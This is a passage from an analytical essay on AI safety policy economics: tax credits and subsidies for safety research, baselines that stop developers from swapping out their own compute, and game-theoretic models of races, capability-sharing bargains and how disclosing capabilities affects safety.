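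In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's calculation with a fictional company that has $1 billion in pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million. Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent would save the company only $2.1 million, about 5 percent of its research costs. An ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

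A developer that makes a loss has no income tax for the credit to reduce, and Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them transfer or trade it.

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme of tax incentives. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's estimate for one week of July 2026 implies a compute ratio of about 16 to 1 within research and development, slightly below that range. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that a government afraid of losing ground to China may reject regulation but accept tax incentives, which can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

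Their scheme combines a credit for safety research with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier version, describes penalties that include tax surcharges for preventable risks. A developer would also have to repay past benefits if its system caused a significant safety failure. Repayment gives the developer a reason to care about results as well as spending, but it would be of little use after a disaster that destroyed the company or the tax authority.

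The research credit draws on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that these companies already had plenty of money. The credit changed which research they chose to fund, and hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. AI companies are also well funded, so Arbel hopes a modest credit could persuade a research director to give the next engineers or chips to the safety team. But medicines have to pass a regulator's tests before they reach patients, while AI safety research has no comparable test to show whether the money produced anything useful.

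Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for a wider set of rewards intended to make companies compete partly on safety. Developers with good safety records would get priority for federal contracts and faster security clearances. Patents on safety methods would let inventors earn modest royalties while rivals used their discoveries. The rewards would also include a presidential medal for safety research, modelled on an American quality award that has no cash prize. Arbel also cites a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But companies have to meet the scheme's standards to join, so many were probably already safer than average.

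Arbel suggests a tax credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, and gives 10 percent as an example. This would reach foreign developers that want American customers. It could also be expensive. If all of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 had qualified, a 10 percent credit would have cost about $1.6 billion, or four and a half times the company's estimated spending on safety compute. The actual cost would be lower because foreign customers and services without a certificate wouldn't qualify. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, and the extra sales could help developers buy compute for capability research.

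Arbel argues that such incentives do not rule out other measures and can prepare the way for stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation has since gone further than its voluntary credit, proposing a framework in August 2026 under which the government would set binding safety standards, accredit outside verifiers and penalise developers that do not comply (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

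### Relabelled work and the choice of baseline

The most serious objection to a research credit, according to Arbel, is that companies could relabel capability research as safety research. Arbel answers that companies already invest so heavily in capability that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations. This answer is convincing for outright fraud, but relabelling may not require an elaborate scheme, because much research serves both purposes and a company can choose the more profitable label. If chips are scarce, a developer can also still use more compute for capability research, however much it already has.

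Narotzki also reports concerns that tax authorities lack the expertise to judge such claims and that companies could move to countries with looser rules. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reply that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They would begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as tests against malicious attacks, and refine them later. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the earlier version of their article, adds that the American tax authority already evaluates research claims and could require detailed records of safety work.

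Even perfect labels would not stop a developer from replacing its own safety compute with the government's, as developer A could in the introduction. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. The government gives it 5 more units that it may use only for safety research. If the developer keeps using its own compute as before, safety research doubles to 10 units. If it moves its own 5 safety units to capability research, safety research stays at 5 and capability research rises to 55.

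The government can prevent this by setting a baseline for the developer's own safety compute. To receive the 5 units, the developer must keep using at least 5 of its own units for safety research, for a total of at least 10. An auditor then has to examine all of the developer's compute, not just the subsidised part.

A fixed baseline becomes too low as the developer grows. If the developer's own compute doubles to 200 units, it might have increased its safety compute to 10 units without the subsidy. A fixed baseline of 5 units would let it use only 5 of its own units for safety and take the other 5 from the government. A baseline of 5 percent of the developer's own compute would rise to 10 units and prevent this.

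The previous-year rule in the American tax proposal has the same weakness. If safety had made up a constant 4 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, the company's safety spending would have risen from about $93 million in the first half of 2025 to $358 million a year later. The $358 million would have qualified for a 25 percent credit, worth about $90 million, even though safety had no higher priority than before.

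Haykel says that the rule is meant to reward new spending, but the worked example applies the credit to all qualifying spending. A developer that increased its research spending from $39 million to $40 million would then receive $10 million for $1 million of extra work. The ordinary federal research credit covers only spending above a base amount. If this credit did the same, the developer would receive $250,000.

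Developers could also time their spending to earn more credit. A company that spends $40 million every year gets nothing, because its spending never exceeds the previous year's. If it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would spend the same in total but earn a $15 million credit every second year. Using average spending over several previous years as the baseline would make this less profitable, but the baseline would also respond more slowly to rapid growth.

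Even a baseline that rises with compute does not show what a developer would have done without the subsidy, since the developer might have planned to give safety a larger share anyway. A safety target removes the need to trace each unit of compute, because it does not matter who paid for the work. But a developer that already meets the target would receive the subsidy for doing nothing new, so the target has to be higher than what developers would achieve without help.

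Developers' records may not be good enough to enforce any of these baselines. Gan notes that Anthropic assesses its compute as a whole instead of by individual workload, and that its estimate of safety's share relied on best-effort labels. Promises to spend compute on safety are also unreliable if nobody can check them. Arbel says that OpenAI's safety team received only 1 to 2 percent of compute, although the company had pledged 20 percent.

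### What extra safety compute could achieve

Even a fully additional subsidy would be worth only as much as the safety research it supported. Gan's paper on compute allocation gives figures for this in a scenario where a single developer takes 18 months at full speed to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The developer's compute doubles every six months and is initially split 50, 5 and 45 percent, as in the fungibility example.

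Half of the usual growth in safety knowledge continues without dedicated compute. The other half scales with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In this scenario, diverting compute from customers to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In a less dangerous version, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent. Over the 18-month period, customers lose services worth about two months of their average use.

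Timing accounts for some of the improvement. The developer starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the gain in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and giving up compute early takes less away from customers because the models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. If the developer instead uses a constant 14.8 percent for safety, with the same total loss to customers, the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 58 percent.

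Gan takes the assumed starting danger of 75 percent and the productivity of safety research from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supposes that a more cautious regime would reduce the danger to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. If safety research is less productive than that implies, extra compute achieves less.

The model also includes no public subsidy and fixes the developer's supply of compute at each date. If a subsidy paid for more compute, customers could keep their services and capability research could continue at the same pace, but taxpayers would bear the cost instead.

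Gan's equations can be used to estimate the effect of the 5-unit subsidy. The table assumes that the subsidy stays at 5 percent of the developer's own compute as that compute grows, and that chip supply is not a constraint.

| Use of the subsidy | Safety research | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 5 | 50 | 75% |
| All additional | 10 | 50 | 65% |
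| Developer moves its own 5 units to capability | 5 | 55 | 76% |

The subsidy lowers the risk by 10 percentage points when the work is additional. If the developer moves its own units instead, the risk rises slightly because the developer reaches the final stage about two weeks earlier and has less time to learn. In the version that starts at 25 percent, the probability falls to about 20 percent if the subsidy is additional and rises to about 26 percent if it is not. A subsidy of this size would have cost about $450 million in the first half of 2026 for a developer with Anthropic's compute bill. The baseline rule would determine whether that money made the developer safer or just sped up its work.

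The estimate leaves out the possibility that rivals speed up in response. In Gan's separate model of racing developers, this cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. Current voluntary commitments also do not ensure that a developer does the extra work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for internal controls and independent audits, but according to Gan it does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

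### Safety research that also advances capability

Some research that developers honestly label as safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, might help a developer both find a dangerous goal and train a better model. A baseline rule does not prevent this, because the developer really has done the extra safety work.

Suppose the 5 subsidised units are fully additional but also advance capability as much as 5 units of ordinary capability research would. Under the same equations, the probability of catastrophe is then about 66 percent, compared with 65 percent when the safety work has no effect on capability. The developer finishes two weeks early but has learned enough to offset most of the added danger.

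Under these assumptions, paying for safety research that also improves capabilities is much better than letting the developer move its own compute. The comparison depends on how productive the safety research is. If the subsidised work taught the developer nothing about safety, subsidising it would be no different from paying for capability research, and the probability would rise to 76 percent. This calculation again leaves out the possibility that faster progress could provoke rivals.

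Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work, and the regulator must choose a fixed split of compute before it knows which version is true. In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, at the main scenario's level of customer sacrifice, the chosen split is within 0.15 percentage points of the best split on the regulator's list of options. Where safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research no longer needs at the end.

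The gap is larger because the safety work then delays progress less and deprives customers of fewer services than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more of it. In Gan's test, knowing in advance whether safety research advances capability would remove the gap, but knowing only whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

This is a reason for a subsidy programme to measure how the funded research affects capability as well as safety. A government could start with small grants in several areas, then pay more for work that improves safety without much effect on capability. Publishing the research would help outsiders judge the results, but it would also give rivals any capability advances in the papers. The tax proposal's exception for sensitive details could limit what rivals learn, but officials would have to decide which findings to withhold.

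## Sharing capabilities in exchange for restraint

A conditional subsidy can require a developer to do more safety work, and a leader in AI can also offer help to a laggard that agrees to forgo some research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states. The laggard stops pursuing transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give the first state to reach it a lasting advantage, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Each state keeps to the deal without a court to enforce it, because breaking it would restart the race.

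### How the bargain works

The race lasts for many periods, each with the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state already knew has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race.
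4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its lead to share.

Each discovery also has ordinary uses worth α per period. A state gets the full α if only it has the discovery, and half if both states have it. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains τ in every later period and the other loses κ.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

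Both states can gain from the arrangement. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research. Having one state do research instead of two halves the number of failures per period. The laggard receives only designs that the leader has already tried, and the model assumes that these cause no further failures.

However, the bargain does not slow the leader down. If the leader makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI, it develops transformative AI after 25 periods on average, whether or not a distant laggard is also racing. The model also omits any danger from transformative AI itself and any choice about safety spending. Stafford and Trager expect a leader without a rival to feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, but they do not model this.

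### How far apart the states must be

Stafford and Trager find that when discoveries have little value in ordinary use, a race is easiest to avoid if one state is far ahead, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing. When ordinary uses are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, and a deal to share capabilities in exchange for restraint may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

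In the main example, the deal holds only when the gap is two discoveries. The table uses the same parameter values: ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1, κ = 4, an expected failure cost of 0.25 for each state doing research, and a discount factor of 0.95 per period. The gains come from solving the model and are measured in units of one period's research cost.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing | Result |
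|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | Race |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | Race |
| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.2 | Race |

A party's outside option is what it expects to get if it races instead of making a deal. When the gap between the leader and the laggard is one, the laggard's outside option is too good to give up. When the gap is three or more, the leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

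High stakes can make the deal easier to reach. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal whatever the gap, but the leader would always break it because it has less to fear from a race. The Goldilocks effect also requires discoveries to be frequent and each one to be unlikely to lead to transformative AI. If ordinary uses are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

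The model does not show how many months a gap of two discoveries represents. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two countries in calendar time. In its calibration, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source shrinks as the gap closes. An agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In one worked example, voluntary cooperation can last just under 19 months.

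If so much knowledge already spreads without a deal, the leader has less to offer. Export controls could make its knowledge scarcer and so more valuable in a bargain. Stafford and Trager count a decision not to impose such controls as a form of sharing.

### Why cash can fail

A leader could pay the laggard not to do research. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race. Paying in instalments avoids that problem but creates another, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none.

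Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then have nothing to fear, so it would stop paying. When the gap is four, the laggard expects the payments to end with the next discovery and would rather race while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this and does not pay at four either. The same reasoning applies at three and at two, so the deal never starts.

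Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays fixed. The laggard remains as serious a competitor as it was at the start, so the leader has the same reason to keep its promise after 20 discoveries as after one.

Cash can work when discoveries are rare, because even a laggard that expects the next one to end its payments may have many periods of income ahead. Stafford and Trager find some cases where cash works and knowledge does not. Knowledge has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Ordinary advances in AI come quickly at present, but if transformative AI is only a few years away, as some developers expect, the knowledge bargain is also harder to sustain.

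### Chips, cloud time and model access

Stafford and Trager do not model compute. Compute could work more like cash or more like knowledge, depending on what the laggard would keep if the leader stopped helping and whether the laggard could use the help for forbidden research.

| Help | Can the leader withdraw it? | Could the laggard still race without it? | Could it speed up forbidden research? |
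|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instalments | Future payments only | Less as the gap grows | Yes |
| Older discoveries | No | Yes | Partly |
| Owned chips | No | Yes, until they are out of date | Yes |
| Cloud time | Yes | Only with other chips | Yes, unless the provider checks |
| Model access | Yes | Only from its own knowledge | Yes, if the model can do AI research |

Model access is the form of sharing closest to a cash payment. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote as another way to compensate the laggard without sharing how the technology works. If the leader in their example gave access to each older discovery instead of explaining it, the laggard would get the same benefit while access lasted, but would have only its original knowledge if the leader cut it off. Starting from a gap of two discoveries, the leader would still have a reason to share the first time. By the leader's second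 discovery, though, the laggard would be four behind in what it knows, and the leader would gain about 9 by ending all access. If it had been sharing knowledge instead, it would lose 0.8 by refusing to share at that point.

Cloud time has the same weakness. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed. This protects the leader, and a provider could also classify workloads to check that the laggard was not training a forbidden model. But the leader's promise was credible because the laggard could resume racing, and a laggard that relied on rented chips and let its own data centres run down would lose that ability.

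Owned chips preserve that ability. They are also riskier to give away than old discoveries, because they work just as well for forbidden research as for permitted research. In the same example, suppose extra chips raised the laggard's chance of a discovery from 40 to 50 percent per period. At a gap of two, racing would then be worth about 15 more to the laggard than the deal, unless it also gained from using the chips for permitted work. Without the extra chips, the laggard did better by accepting the deal.

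Chips with built-in limits could reduce this temptation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much a state would improve its chance of winning if it broke the agreement first. A chip that could not be used in very large training runs would keep that improvement small. Dennis and colleagues warn that such controls still need substantial research. Controls that worked perfectly would protect the leader, but they would also prevent the laggard from using the chips to compete if the leader broke the agreement.

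A leader could combine these forms of help, for example by sharing enough older methods to keep the laggard competitive and providing the rest of the agreed help as model access. Publishing a model's weights would be as irreversible as sharing knowledge, but it would help every rival, including those that had not promised any restraint.

### When the states cannot watch each other

In the basic model, each state can see whether the other is keeping its promise. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions, which they solve by computer.

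In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret. It still receives the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind, and it might overtake the leader. But using its secret discoveries openly would reveal the research, as would a failure. For some parameter values the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share in the first place. The deal can survive if transformative AI is many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging.

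In the second extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one on a fixed schedule, whatever it has found. If the leader makes a discovery in a quarter of periods and must share one every four periods, it will make none in about 32 percent of those four-period intervals, and a few such intervals could use up its lead. When the leader has nothing left to share, the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, and the deal ends. Such a deal can still be worthwhile while it lasts if the value and frequency of ordinary discoveries are in a middle range and transformative AI is distant.

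Each extension removes the monitoring of one state but leaves the other's behaviour visible, so neither shows that a deal could survive if both could hide what they were doing, as real rivals would try to. Stafford and Trager accept that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice. The parties in their model also know the size of the gap when they make the deal, but real ones would have to bargain without knowing it.

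### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members agreed to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these states are not building weapons and helps them use nuclear power safely.

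In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. There are only nine today, although about 40 states could build the weapons.

The treaty's history fits the model in some ways. The first American and Soviet draft banned the spread of weapons without promising technology in return. Many states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added articles protecting access to civilian technology. In the model's terms, these states were close enough to a bomb to be a threat but not so close that they preferred to continue towards one.

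The historian Dane Swango disputes this account. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it shared technology with some states that had not joined. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to persuading other states to accept the treaty. Alliances may have mattered as much, because a state under American nuclear protection had less need for a bomb of its own.

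Civilian nuclear assistance may also have spread the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite work by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as evidence that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join, because most suppliers began to require membership in non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974.

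These findings could all be true, because civilian help can make a weapon easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a state less willing to try. But the evidence does not easily separate cause from selection. A government that already wanted a bomb might have sought more civilian help, and one that did not want one would have found the treaty easy to sign.

The conditions matter because they apply to particular steps between a reactor and a weapon. According to New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, American law requires partners to accept IAEA safeguards, physically protect nuclear material, and get US consent before enriching, reprocessing or transferring US-supplied material. Enrichment and reprocessing can produce the material for a bomb, and they need specialised plants that inspectors can look for.

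AI has no equally clear line between permitted and forbidden technology, because developers can use the same chips, and many of the same methods, to train either kind of model. An agreement could limit the size of training runs, but as methods improve, smaller runs would produce more capable models. The evidence that civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons capability is therefore a more serious warning for AI.

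The states that accepted the nuclear bargain were also mostly not great powers. Stafford and Trager note that, when giving up a technology, minor powers with a protector will take risks that major powers would not. Dennis and colleagues add that the lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious. A great power that was second in AI would have to accept a similar inequality without a protector.

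### Sharing safety technology with a rival

A leader can also help a rival become safer without asking it to give anything up. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether a state can help a rival with safety depends partly on the technology. Rivals can share a simple safety idea in a conversation, but a complex one requires their experts to work together closely, which needs established contacts and can expose secrets about the weapons.

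The same problem arises with AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. Such talks would give away less, but they would not help a developer that lacked the technical means to make its system safe.

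The contacts needed for such cooperation are currently weak. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI, an American nuclear-risk non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026. If the two governments can barely discuss how to secure nuclear material, they will probably find it harder to exchange methods for controlling advanced AI.

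### Sharing resources, access or profits

Dennis and colleagues consider a wider set of reasons for sharing AI internationally, including economic growth in poorer countries and those countries' ability to develop technology themselves. They compare sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the profits.

Sharing resources such as compute, data and expertise does most to help a country build its own systems. It also carries the greatest risk of adding a competitor, because narrowing the gap could lead a state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A single resource may achieve little without the others, since a country with chips but no engineers cannot train an advanced model. Compute could therefore be safer to share with a country that has few AI researchers, but also less useful to it.

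Access to finished systems spares the recipient the cost of developing them and lets the provider keep some control. The provider can use that control to coerce the recipient. A country that had built its public services around a foreign model would find it hard to refuse the provider's later demands. A leading state could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restrictions as if this were a benefit.

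Money is the most flexible form of help, but a promise to share future profits is hard to enforce across borders. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would commit AI companies to donating part of their profits above a very high threshold, before they know whether they will reach it. OpenAI began with a structure of this kind, which capped investors' returns, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon the cap to attract investment.

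One argument for sharing benefits is that it could discourage racing by making it less harmful to lose. This conflicts with one result of the knowledge bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares only because it fears losing. If both states promised to share their winnings, that fear could become too weak to sustain the deal. A promise by the leader alone would make winning less attractive to it, but losing would be just as harmful. Lower stakes might still make a race safer by reducing the pressure to cut corners, an effect the model leaves out.

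Dennis and colleagues recommend immediate action on digital infrastructure and narrow AI applications for purposes such as healthcare and farming, because these carry little risk. They could help poorer countries a great deal, but are unlikely to persuade a state that could build transformative AI to stop trying.

### When companies bargain and a government can enforce contracts

Two companies in the same country can ask a court to enforce their agreement, which removes the main advantage of sharing knowledge over paying cash. A leader could promise ten years of payments and still be legally bound to make them after the laggard had fallen too far behind to compete, so the laggard would not need to remain a competitive threat to be paid.

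Cloud time and model access also become more useful. A contract could guarantee a lagging developer a fixed amount of compute for several years and require the leading developer to compensate it if the leader withdrew early. In return, the lagging developer would promise not to train models above an agreed level of capability. A government could pay for part of the compute, which would make the arrangement a subsidy conditional on restraint.

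A court could not enforce such a contract without evidence, so someone would still have to monitor the laggard's research. Damages might also be too small to deter a breach. A $10 billion penalty would not deter a company that expected to gain $500 billion from winning the race, so the government would need the power to stop the forbidden work. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since it may be illegal for one company to pay another not to develop a product. If the laggard is in another country, the leader may have no court to turn to and would have to rely on something like the bargain between states.

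Companies might restrain themselves without any payment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and when the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leading company pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the rival develops at full speed. This reverses Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the laggard holds back.

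The level of danger determines whether sharing capabilities in exchange for restraint can work. Suppose two companies' profits would each grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, safety knowledge advanced half as fast as the companies did, and the annual risk of disaster were constant once they were ahead of safety knowledge. Both would then prefer pacing themselves forever to racing forever only if that risk were above about 10 percent. At low risk, the companies race. In a middle range, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

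*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more sceptical of voluntary pauses and argues that they leave the reasons for racing unchanged. It models the advantage of deploying first, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model companies that keep adjusting to each other. The sceptical view would be closer to the truth if one company could win decisively before its rival reacted.

Companies may also share capabilities without promising any restraint. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) considers deals in which developers pool compute, data and discoveries. These deals make each company more capable, which leaves less time for safety research before deployment. If a developer's AI assets normally grow in value by 20 percent a year, a deal that adds 5 percent to that value brings deployment forward by about three months.

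Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange such deals and charge a fee equal to the extra damage each deal was likely to cause. The broker would spend the fees on AI safety research. Companies would use the broker because finding compatible projects and agreeing terms on their own is expensive. But if the funded research advanced AI capabilities enough, more deals would make the race more dangerous. The scheme therefore depends, as a safety subsidy does, on distinguishing safety research from capability research.

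Stafford and Trager suggest, as a topic for future research, that a government or other outside body could also promise to help the safest developer if its rivals raced unsafely. If the rivals believed this, they would hold back and the government would never have to spend the money. But keeping the promise would add compute to a race that was already unsafe. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a modest subsidy to one developer can lower safety, so the promised help would have to be very large. A rival that doubted the government would pay for it would have little reason to slow down.

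## Disclosure and dangerous demands when capabilities are uncertain

In Stafford and Trager's bargaining model, states know how far apart they are, but real developers have to guess. A government programme changes those guesses, because developers describe themselves when they apply for help and rivals can often see who received it. With better information, a developer that is far behind may give up, but two close rivals can also learn that taking slightly less care over safety could decide the race.

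### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the report behind their 2016 article, gives the simplest model of how information affects a race to build advanced AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

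Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to a losing team, where η is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At η = 1 a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster, and at η = 0 it does not care who wins. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than corner-cutting, which can add at most one point to a team's score.

With two teams, the safety level depends on what they know:

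- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ/(2η).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + η), so weak teams take the most risk.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead, Δ, divided by η.

Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. The last formula comes from the laggard's choice. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard can narrowly overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and then expects a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − η). Overtaking is better for the laggard whenever s is greater than Δ/η, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level. A leader with a tiny lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

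The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to several races between two teams.

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if each knows only its own capability | Disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

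Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information means more danger, but their formulas only partly support this. In their model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, including their own. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own.

At high μ, private information is much safer than public information. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ.

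Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers had almost no knowledge of their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Leading developers now have scaling laws and years of results to go on, so the safest case, in which no team knows its own capability, is probably no longer available.

### Races that a small lead does not decide

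The team with the better score might still lose to a lucky rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs and the same safety choice but let the weaker performer win some of the time. Two states compete, and each one's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability:

exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

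The decisiveness parameter m measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

The next table gives this model's solution for two states that know each other's capability, with enmity at 0.9. The last two columns show the chance that the winner avoids a disaster.

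| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety if equally capable | Safety if 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | 65% | 37% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% | 46% |

At m = 2, cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that even equally capable states take full precautions. At m = 20, two states that learn they are equally capable nearly abandon safety, while two that learn they are far apart take much more care. Revealing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous, and the added danger grows with decisiveness.

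When each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. These states keep taking risks as decisiveness falls, whereas close rivals that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. Public information is therefore safer than private information when decisiveness is low. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer once decisiveness (m) rises above about 6.

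That level is not extreme, since a lead of 0.1, about 7 percent of the range of capabilities, gives a 65 percent chance of winning. If the better performer always wins at these values, the formulas from the earlier model give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases. So in this example public information does extra harm only when the race is decisive but still leaves room for luck. With a wider range of capabilities, public information remains worse even without luck.

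Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case in which the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Risk then rises regardless of what the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and the loser is usually the less careful of the two.

This model treats capability as fixed and leaves out compute purchases, so it can represent a subsidy only as a change in a state's capability or in what its rival knows. It also assumes that the states agree on how decisive the race is. Real developers might disagree, and one that wrongly thought a small lead would be decisive would cut corners on safety needlessly.

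### Judging how decisive a race is

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is probably high when participants expect fast progress and are sure of the key technical facts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain. The United States then spent heavily on the bomb and went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

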